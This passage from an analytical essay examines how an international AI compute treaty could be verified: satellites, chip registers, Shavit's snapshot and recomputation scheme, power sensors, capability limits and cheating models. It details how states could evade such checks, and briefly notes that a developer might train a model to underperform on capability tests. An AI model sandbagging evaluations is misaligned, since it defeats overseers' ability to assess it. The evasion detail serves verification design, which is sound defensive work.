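Some of this gap seems to come from limited effort rather than Chinese concealment. Everlyn and colleagues track, building by building, more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They sell the data, so outsiders can't easily check it. They also note that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, which makes it hard to set the baseline a treaty would need.

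A bigger problem for verification is that Epoch learns of most sites in its database from company announcements, the press and other people's lists, and only then looks for images. It sometimes finds sites by accident. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while searching for a Meta one in Ohio, but those companies weren't hiding them. FAS doubts that analysts could reliably identify even a very large data centre without knowing where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. It describes automated searching as still mostly conceptual.

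Intelligence agencies should be able to detect more than Epoch can. Epoch's record of Horinger uses seven high-resolution images taken over about three years, and its newest image of Zhangbei was seven months old when it last updated that page. A government with its own satellites can photograph a suspicious place far more often and search whole provinces for cleared land and new substations. The agencies' actual capabilities are secret, so the public record probably understates what can be detected, by an unknown amount.

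### What images leave open

Even if a satellite has found the 450-megawatt site and everyone agrees about its size, the images can't establish whether the chips are training a model or serving one to customers. DeepSeek, for instance, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. That information came from people familiar with the project, and the building would look the same if DeepSeek decided to use the chips for training instead.

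Ownership can be just as unclear. VNET, which leases out data centres, built the Ulanqab campus in the table. Epoch lists ByteDance as both the owner and the user of the chips there, but marks each entry "speculative". If training at the site broke a limit, the other government would not know which company to accuse.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as feasible within a year but unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Thermal images may help a little. Data centres tend to stay at a steady temperature because their chips run day and night, and a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. An analyst might learn from such images that a building was busy, but would need access to the inside to find out what it was computing.

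### Could China hide a site?

Sceptics reply that a cheating state would not build a giant campus in plain view. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between secret clusters that stand alone and those inside data centres the verifier already knows about. They treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, and the possibility of hidden sites is a good reason to do so.

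Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that remote observation could miss a standalone cluster if it is underground or in a building that resembles another kind of industrial plant. But a hidden site still has to be built, supplied with hundreds of megawatts of power and cooled. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would probably work well for tracking the construction of an underwater site but poorly for monitoring it once finished, and that no single method of detection suffices. Geophysical sensors can also detect digging or underground machinery. *How to Catch a GPU* calls such sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", so an agency would need a suspect location before using it.

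Ordinary data centres are probably a better hiding place. The 450-megawatt site would be less than 2% of the Chinese capacity that Everlyn and colleagues track, and they report high vacancy rates. AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so a hall designed for ordinary servers would normally need new cooling equipment that a verifier could see. But an operator could fill a half-empty AI hall without adding visible equipment. If the occupancy figure for Horinger is right, its four buildings have about 70 megawatts of unused capacity, enough for another 33,000 H100-equivalents.

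Some data center designs also have little cooling equipment visible from above. Amazon's standard building has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 tour of an 800-megawatt campus under construction whose cooling design has no central chillers. The project is openly commercial and its owners let foreign analysts in, but a model that counts chillers would need recalibrating for sites like it, even if nobody were trying to cheat.

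### Training spread over many sites

A state could also divide one training run among many smaller data centres. Inside a single building, chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step over very fast connections, but over long distances this exchange becomes a bottleneck. The sites can instead train separate copies of the model and merge them at intervals, which requires less communication but can make learning less efficient.

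Companies have trained frontier models across several sites when they owned good networks between them. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 this way. Developers have openly described only much smaller runs over the ordinary internet. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines on three continents, has 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one part in 17,000 of the 10^27 FLOP run. Its chips spent 83% of the time computing rather than waiting for the network when the machines were spread across continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

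China has built a network that might suit larger training runs split across data centres. It links 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that it reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor's blog, and the claim is hard to interpret without knowing which workload produced it. A verifier would still be unwise to assume that long distances make training impractical.

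If a cheater accepts a 20% loss of efficiency, the 320,000-chip run needs 400,000 chips to finish in the same ninety days. Spread over forty sites, each would hold 10,000 chips and draw 14 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese ones. Hanso (2025) gives a Chinese count of 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in China in 2023. Satellite images are unlikely to identify the cheater's forty sites among so many.

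But a cheater who spreads the run out to avoid satellites is more exposed to chip accounting and spies. The run needs more chips in total, so the cheater has to keep more of them off any register. Forty sites also need forty sets of staff, any of whom might talk, and the sites have to exchange data over lines that somebody could tap.

Better algorithms would eventually remove the need to spread the project across sites. If compute requirements halved every year, the whole project would fit into one of those 14-megawatt sites after five years. Observation from outside is a fairly strong check on today's largest runs, but it will weaken at about the same rate as a fixed FLOP limit.

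### Electricity, purchases, intercepts and people

Electricity records might reveal a site that images miss. National totals are too coarse for this. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's power, so a 450-megawatt site would use less than 0.04%. An analyst would need figures for a single substation or district. Even those leave some doubt, since smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power all day. The records are most useful when combined with images, to identify a nondescript building that consumes as much power as a small city. China's grid companies are state-owned, so a foreign government would have to obtain the figures by treaty or steal them, and Beijing could falsify any figures it supplied.

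Wasil and colleagues mention an encouraging precedent, in which economists compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth and concluded that the official figures might be exaggerated. A state that falsifies one set of figures has to keep it consistent with all the others. However, a single hidden data centre would leave a much smaller discrepancy than one involving a whole economy.

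Purchases also leave traces. At Epoch's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the example site would cost about $13.5 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, so none of them could easily hide that much in its published accounts. But ByteDance, the largest spender, is private, and governments have budgets they don't publish. Chinese banks would also have no reason to report suspicious payments to Washington.

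Chinese sources publish a surprising amount about commercial projects. Strider and SCSP (2025), an intelligence firm and an American think tank, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres, and cited a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 such centres built or announced by mid-2024. A local government published the completion filing for one of the Horinger buildings. Tom's Hardware reported on plans for 39 data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and said local officials were offering discounts to attract investors. It also reported that Chinese companies tend not to disclose details of their clusters. Officials publicise these projects to attract investment and gain credit. They would have no such motive in a covert project, and Beijing could order them to keep quiet, so the information available now is a poor guide to what a treaty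 verifier would get.

Intercepting communications could help most in detecting training spread over several sites. *How to Catch a GPU* describes monitoring network traffic for the patterns that large training runs produce. A run split across forty sites would have to exchange updates over long-distance cables, whereas most traffic from a run in one building stays inside it. State companies run China's main networks, which makes tapping them harder, and encryption would hide the content of the traffic but not necessarily its volume and timing. Intelligence agencies could also intercept the emails and calls of the people involved. The agencies will not say how often they succeed, and a government that accused China on this basis might have to reveal its source to be believed.

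Insiders can reveal what the chips are doing and on whose orders, which every other method struggles to show. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects in a single zone of Inner Mongolia, but most of those workers could reveal only that a building exists, which satellites can often detect anyway. The engineers who know what a model is for are far fewer in number, and the security services can watch them closely.

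In the United States, an employee who noticed a violation could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer would have to contact a foreign government and risk prison, or leave the country while family members remained there. A treaty could require private interviews with staff, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but China would have to agree to them and the engineers would have to believe it was safe to talk. A defector might reach an agency in the first week of a covert project or after it had finished, so nobody could plan for a twelve-month breakout time by relying on defectors.

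## Engineering studies of checks inside data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, and with the right equipment they might also establish what the chips have been computing. Most of the engineering studies assume a cap on the FLOP in any one training run. Under the procedure for a known site, inspectors register every chip, confirm that the chips stay there, obtain a record of the chips' work, and recompute random pieces of that work to check the record.

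### Counting the chips and keeping them in place

Every advanced chip has a serial number, so under a registration scheme inspectors compare the numbers in the racks with the owner's declared list. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors add up the site's computing speed, look for tampering and examine the records of large training runs. Their ten verification methods range from satellites to self-reporting chips. They expect a cheater to hide hardware, falsify the logs or move the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer.

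*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, so a count in March does not prove that the chips are still there in April. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose installing security cameras to cover the time between visits.

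Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying this method on export controls before it is needed for a treaty. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up. The test could show whether a chip is in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in. Its main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart point out, is that an owner who extracts the secret key can have another machine answer in the chip's place.

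### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

The rest of the procedure comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which set out to show how governments could enforce rules on training while developers kept their models and data secret. The rules could limit total FLOP, forbid certain training data, or cap a model's score on a test.

In this scheme, each chip's firmware (its low-level software) pauses at random moments and copies whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the firmware records only a hash, a short code calculated from the data that practically no other data would produce. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a permitted model before each snapshot.

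The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and complete copies of the model, known as checkpoints, saved at regular intervals. When inspectors later pick a chip and read its hashes, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed snapshots. Refusing would suggest guilt, as it would in a financial audit.

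Inspectors then have to find out whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They start from the first checkpoint in a pair, *W*ᵢ, apply the declared data for *k* steps, and compare their result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint the developer declared. They accept the segment if

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*

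The left side is the distance between the two sets of numbers. The small allowance *ε* is needed because real hardware gives slightly different results each time it runs the same computation.

Checking a small random sample of a transcript's segments can reveal false ones. If 5% of the segments are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05. In a transcript with 10,000 segments, checking 59 means repeating about 0.6% of the work.

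For the same reason, inspectors would need to check few chips. The 320,000-chip run would occupy about 1.6% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If all 20 million were actual H100s, and every chip in the run held an incriminating snapshot, inspectors who checked 143 random chips would have a 90% chance of catching the run. If they sampled only China's roughly two million chips, 14 would be enough. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the cheater, because inspectors could sample more times.

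Shavit did this calculation for a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP, hidden anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching it within a month of the run ending would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Owners who did not want foreigners in their buildings could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

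These odds apply only to registered chips. A project that ran entirely on smuggled or unrecorded chips would never be sampled, so the small samples show that inspection is cheap, but not whether China could hide chips. Shavit also promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run crossed the limit is not evidence of a violation. Chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, would need an exemption until there is a reliable way to distinguish that work from training.

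### Forged transcripts

The biggest gap in the scheme is that Shavit left open how to prevent forgery. A cheating government might use more resources than the original training required to construct a false transcript that ends at the real snapshot. Other researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the recomputation test, which was designed to settle who owns a model.

Baker and colleagues compile the defences proposed since then. The developer must start training from verifiably random numbers and use the data in a verifiably random order, which makes it much harder to steer a fake run towards a chosen result. Models also tend to memorise the data they were most recently trained on, so inspectors can test whether a checkpoint has memorised the data supposedly used just before it was saved. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

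If a cheater joined the beginning of one genuine run to the end of another, every segment would be real except the one at the join, and a check of 59 random segments would almost certainly miss it. Inspectors would instead need a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment, such as a search for abrupt jumps in the model's numbers. They would also need to check the developer's code, because a program that appears to train a model might just copy in finished numbers hidden in the data.

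Different makes of chip give slightly different results for the same computation, so an American inspector who used Nvidia chips to repeat part of a training run done on Huawei chips would find discrepancies even if the developer was honest. The inspector could model these differences statistically or use Huawei chips for the test, but would then have to trust the Huawei chips.

### Instruments beside the chips

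Shavit's scheme works only if the chips report accurately on how their owner uses them. Later work differs mainly in also gathering evidence outside the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a hostile government. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technology. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

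They also take on a broader task than a FLOP cap. They want to verify any rule about models, data or code, provided the activity uses thousands of chips for months. This requires inspectors to confirm that declared work happened as declared, that it complied with the rule, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large group of chips is hidden. The study describes six largely independent "layers", each meant to cover all of this:

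- security features inside the chips
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers
- analogue sensors, which measure things like electric current
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The strongest network taps would read all the traffic between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to make room for them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world. This requires far fewer devices, but most of a training run's traffic stays inside the building, so inspectors would still need other evidence of what happened there.

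Sensors would help with compute accounting, which means checking whether the declared work adds up to nearly everything the chips could have done. If it does, the chips had no capacity left for a large secret run. But power use doesn't translate neatly into FLOP. Depending on the task and the software, a chip may do anything from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it is capable of. Suppose inspectors accounted for 95% of the work at a site capable of 10^27 FLOP in ninety days. The remaining 5% would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little for a secret frontier run but more than Meta's largest Llama model needed in 2024.

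Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that needs no access to the developer's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because text contains little data. A training run across many groups would have to exchange adjustments to the whole model. For a model with 400 billion numbers, at two bytes each, the adjustments would total 800 gigabytes and take more than nine days to pass through a connection of one megabyte per second. Developers can compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, as companies that train over the internet do, so the connection would have to be slow enough to prevent training even with those methods.

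### A prototype from November 2026

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of a sensor. Kimpson clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, served a small model or trained it. A program learned the current patterns of idling and serving and raised an alarm at anything else. It needed no examples of training, which matters because inspectors can't predict every way a cheater might disguise training.

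The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two other 2026 studies that Kimpson describes trained classifiers on labelled examples, which is the usual approach. The classifiers' overall accuracy was 97% and 98%, but detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises that were not in their training examples. In one of those studies, an additional test raised detection back to at least 98%.

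The new method fails badly if the operator can interfere while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recording used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all. It showed no sign of a fault, and a test with an obvious training job would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still detected such jobs. Inspectors would therefore need full control of the chip during that recording.

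The test also used one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. At the same false alarm rate, 320,000 monitored chips would produce about 36,000 alarms an hour. That may be manageable, since a big secret run would trigger thousands of sensors at once and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. But the test does not demonstrate a working system for a large data centre.

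### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes this much harder. In this later stage of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, while learning from them usually takes six. Inference therefore uses a quarter of the FLOP if the developer learns from every attempt, and 84% if it produces sixteen attempts for each one it learns from.

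The developer can also generate the attempts in one building full of chips and adjust the model on a much smaller group of chips elsewhere. The chips in the big building do the same work as chips that serve customers, so a current sensor there would probably not raise an alarm. (Kimpson's training jobs did not include reinforcement learning.) An inspector who counted only the FLOP used for adjustments would miss most of the run's computation.

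Slow connections would help somewhat, because the chips writing the attempts need a fresh copy of the model whenever it improves. At a megabyte per second, they would always be using a version more than nine days old. But a developer can put the improvements into a small add-on and send only that. Mixing such add-ons with other work was also among the disguises that often got past the detectors in the two classifier studies from 2026.

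Another approach is to allow inference only with registered models that don't change. Inspectors would pick random questions from the logs, put them to the registered copy, and check whether its answers matched the logged ones. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove most of the randomness from inference at low cost, which would make this comparison practical. It would show that the chips ran the approved model, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Somebody could grade them and use them to train another model, as in distillation.

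Inspectors would therefore have to trace the data wherever training is allowed. For text that a model wrote, Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer provide the program that generated it. Some of the best protections against forged transcripts still don't work for reinforcement learning. As Shavit noted, a developer can't commit to its training data in advance because the model hasn't written it yet. The developer can't put the data in a random order either, because each batch depends on the preceding version of the model.

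In principle, inspectors could replay this kind of training too. They would start from a checkpoint, use the recorded random numbers to regenerate the attempts, and repeat the adjustment. An attempt that involved a live website or another company's software might turn out differently on replay, so the developer would have to record what the website or software returned, and the inspectors would have to trust that recording. Replay seems plausible for mathematics problems, but much less so for agents that work for hours on the open internet.

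If negotiators write a cap that covers the inference used to create training data, they close a loophole, but inspectors would then have to distinguish that inference from ordinary inference. A cap on all inference would be easier to check, but it would shut down commercial services. I don't see a version of the rule that avoids both problems.

### Protecting secrets from inspectors

Neither government would give the other its best models, training data or methods. Shavit proposed running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips not connected to any network. The developer first gives inspectors a hash of its training transcript, so that it can't substitute an altered one later. It then loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which runs the agreed checks and releases only the results.

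Baker and colleagues explain how both sides could trust such a room. The inspectors provide and guard the computers, which protects the results from manipulation. The host controls everything around them and can block radio signals, cut the cables and search people on the way out. A thousand yes-or-no results leaving the room would total only 125 bytes, far too few to contain a stolen 800-gigabyte model.

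A room that could recompute 1% of a 10^27 FLOP run in ninety days would need 3,200 chips and draw about 4.5 megawatts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has two main requirements. The first is to build a similar facility for the whole world, which the paper calls a mutually verified data centre, and the second is to install new, narrow-purpose monitoring hardware inside the data centres under inspection.

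An alternative is to use chips that support Confidential Computing, a set of built-in security features that lets two parties run an agreed program on each other's data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. The pilot is encouraging for cooperation between a company and a regulator, but hostile states would attack the chips much harder than either of those would.

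### The fear of tampered hardware

A device that one government considers a safeguard may seem threatening to the other. Washington would worry that Chinese-made chips kept false logs. Beijing would have similar doubts about American chips, and would also worry that foreign sensors might transmit secrets or shut down its data centres remotely. Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. That would make enforcement easy, but China would have to accept an off switch that it did not fully control. Requiring several parties to approve any refusal to renew a licence might reduce this fear a little.

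For sensors and taps, Baker and colleagues recommend a single simple design that both countries have examined. Each side could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The devices would stay off the internet. This approach should work better for a current probe than for an AI chip, which is far more complicated. One of their interviewees estimated that checking an AI chip's behaviour by imitating it on trusted hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computation as using the chip itself.

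If inspectors publish their tests, both sides can confirm that the tests contain no tricks, but a cheater can prepare for them. Shavit would keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A developer would accept secret tests more readily if it could limit how much information they revealed.

### How soon the methods could work

The table sets out what each of the main studies proposes to check and how ready its methods are.

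| Study | Rule to verify | Main mechanisms | Readiness, time and cost | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Limits on a run's FLOP, data, methods or test scores | Chip register, snapshots, transcripts, recomputation | Needs research; about 232 inspectors for runs of 10^25 FLOP | Forged transcripts; older chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | No unauthorised training runs or data centres | Ten methods, including inspections and chip tracking | Some ready; chip-based methods need development | Intrusiveness; chips already in circulation |
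| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations; no large training runs; genuine model tests | Inspections, cameras, slow connections, add-on security processors | Inspections at once; one add-on design in under two years; most methods need years | Distributed training; better algorithms |
| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on models, data or code at large scale | Six layers | Staff-based layers first; technical layers need major progress | Insecure chips; imprecise sensors |
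| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computation in data centres | Monitoring hardware and a mutually verified data centre | Not verifiable today; verifiable after five years of serious effort | Secrecy; AI in weapons and other mobile devices |

The add-on processor in the Scher and Thiergart row would sit beside an existing AI chip, record snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. A sealed enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. The estimate leaves out the time to manufacture and install the processors, and a large site would need hundreds of thousands of them.

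The Oxford-led estimate of five years rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues suppose that developers can spread training over small data centres at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for work they have to keep secret. A plan that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But five years is much longer than the six to twelve months that Amodei's September warning covered.

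Little money had gone into speeding up development when Baker and colleagues wrote. They list $4.1 million in grants for add-on processors in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. Even at the upper estimate, the total is about a thousandth of the cost of the 450-megawatt site. Most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Some of the delay therefore reflects neglect, and a serious government programme might beat the historical pace.

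Both governments could also start with cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who live at a site, watch the cameras and talk to the staff do not need a perfect sensor, but they see far more than a sensor would, and the deeper they look, the more a host will object. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the highest level of assurance in one auditing framework is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. That level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of chips and constant monitoring. A regime that began next year would probably be much more intrusive than one that began in 2031, and would also miss more.

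### Limiting ability instead of compute

OpenAI's leaders would rather limit how capable a model becomes than cap the FLOP used to train it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits in an essay of 22 November 2026, with perplexity as the shared measure. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superhuman AI may become. Under their proposal, safeguards must be in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

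Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each fragment, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Over *N* fragments,

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI runs the test on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematics problems once it reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability for the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

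A limit on test scores is attractive for a treaty because better algorithms would not weaken it. A developer that reached the forbidden score with a tenth of the usual compute would still have broken the limit. The test is also quick, and it produces a single number that could leave a trusted cluster without revealing much else.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and explaining why nobody could compare it with OpenAI's. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales differ. An international body could fix this by writing a common test and keeping it secret. It would also have to measure loss per character, because different models split text into fragments of different lengths, and agree on how much of the text should be Chinese.

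A common test would not answer Kaplan's other objection. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, and a cap on that earlier training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an internal capability index at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The gap comes from what OpenAI did after the initial training, so a treaty based on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals.

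Any capability limit also gives developers who want to continue a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. A developer could train its model to underperform on the test, or submit a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors confirm that the tested model is identical to the one in use or in training, and they warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

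Even a perfect capability test would apply only to models that somebody submits. To show that China had no stronger model elsewhere, inspectors would still need the chip register and the check on undeclared work, so a capability limit would require these checks in addition to its own tests. For a deal between rivals, I would start with the compute limit, since its violations leave more physical evidence, and use capability tests to decide when to tighten it. Neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks. Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators who work inside the companies, but admitting an American evaluator would be a much bigger step for DeepSeek than for Anthropic.

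## Models of cheating and bargaining

No check on a data centre is certain to catch a cheater, and a government may refuse the checks that work best. Economists and political scientists have built models of both problems. These models use invented payoffs, so they can't predict what Beijing or Washington would do, but they can show how good verification has to be and which beliefs would change that requirement.

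### How separate checks combine

Suppose a treaty uses satellites, a chip register, sensors in data centres, interviews with staff, and spies, and each has a 30% chance of catching a covert project. If the five work independently, the chance that all of them miss the project is 0.7^5, or 17%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 83%. Baker and colleagues rely on this effect when they recommend six "largely independent" layers of verification.

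The true figure would be lower, because one deception can defeat several checks. If a government puts smuggled chips in an undeclared building, neither the register nor the sensors will cover them, and the other three checks will catch the project only 66% of the time (1 − 0.7^3). If it also picks a small and loyal staff, interviews and spies will probably fail together, leaving only the satellites, with their 30% chance of detection. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work the most readily available layers. All three depend heavily on what a few insiders reveal, so they are probably less independent than the six separate headings suggest.

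Combining checks also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the five checks has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 23%. If the chance that a state is cheating is one in twenty, an alarm has only about a one in six chance of being correct, even with the full 83% detection rate. The accuser therefore needs more evidence before it acts.

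There are few published estimates of the real chance of catching a covert national project. *How to Catch a GPU* calls the combined power of all methods "hard to estimate from public information" and instead gives an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million chips produced, analysts can trace 15.7 million to an owner and could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster of that size could do the 10^27 FLOP run in a month, although the survey considers even 100,000 chips difficult to conceal.

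*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least part of a covert project within two years, by which time the hidden computing would have lost much of its value. It assumes the cheater hides "islands" of up to 2,048 chips inside factories that already use a lot of electricity. The largest islands draw 3.3 megawatts each, and the study estimates that fewer than a thousand sites could hide one without it exceeding a fifth of their normal load.

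Hiding 320,000 chips this way would take 157 of the largest islands. If those 157 were among a thousand possible hosts, inspectors who visited 18 hosts at random would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 157. This encouraging result assumes that inspectors have a complete list of hosts, are allowed to enter any of them and recognise what they find. The study maps American industrial sites, and China has more heavy industry to search.

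A 95% target is close to nuclear practice. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the IAEA's modelling standard is about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Neither figure is an estimate of what inspectors of AI training could achieve today.

### When cheating pays

How much detection is enough depends on what the cheater expects to win and lose. Let *W* be the gain from cheating undetected, *S* the loss if the other side catches it, and *R* the value of complying. With detection probability *p*, a cheater expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pS*. Complying is better when *R* is larger than this, which rearranges to

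*p* > (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *S*)

With *W* = 100, *R* = 20 and *S* = 60, the probability of detection has to be above 50%. Five independent checks would easily exceed that threshold, but the satellites alone would not reach it. The table varies one or two of these values at a time.

| Situation | *W* | *R* | *S* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| Winner takes all | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 92% |
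| Winner takes all, with a far heavier penalty | 1,000 | 20 | 960 | 50% |
| Compliance is worth nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 | 63% |
| Compliance is worth more | 100 | 50 | 60 | 31% |

The winner-takes-all belief is common in both the American and the Chinese debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In an earlier Lawfare essay, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib described the prize as unassailable military dominance and second place as possible annihilation. They think the race is misguided, but a leader who accepts that description has a very large *W* and would give up cheating only if detection seemed nearly certain.

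Fear of losing control lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If a leader values victory at 1,000 but sees a 30% chance that the project ends in a disaster worth −2,000, the gamble is worth 700 − 600 = 100, and the required detection rate drops back to 50%. If the fear is strong enough, *W* falls below *R* and the state has no reason to cheat, even without monitoring.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which racing makes sense only for a country that expects the other to race. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the other country also holds back is above one in nine. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin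 and Kelly, 2026) also argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

The usual reply is that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back. Each description could fit some leaders. A president convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable faces the trust dilemma, while one who trusts engineers to control it faces the prisoner's dilemma. A verification regime has to deter the confident leader, and it is hard to know which kind of leader is in power.

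### Catching the cheater in time

The *p* in the inequality is the chance of catching a cheater before breakout, because the other side may be unable to impose the loss *S* afterwards. If the five checks have an 83% chance of catching a project within two years, and the rate of detection is constant, they have a 59% chance of catching it within one year and a 36% chance within six months.

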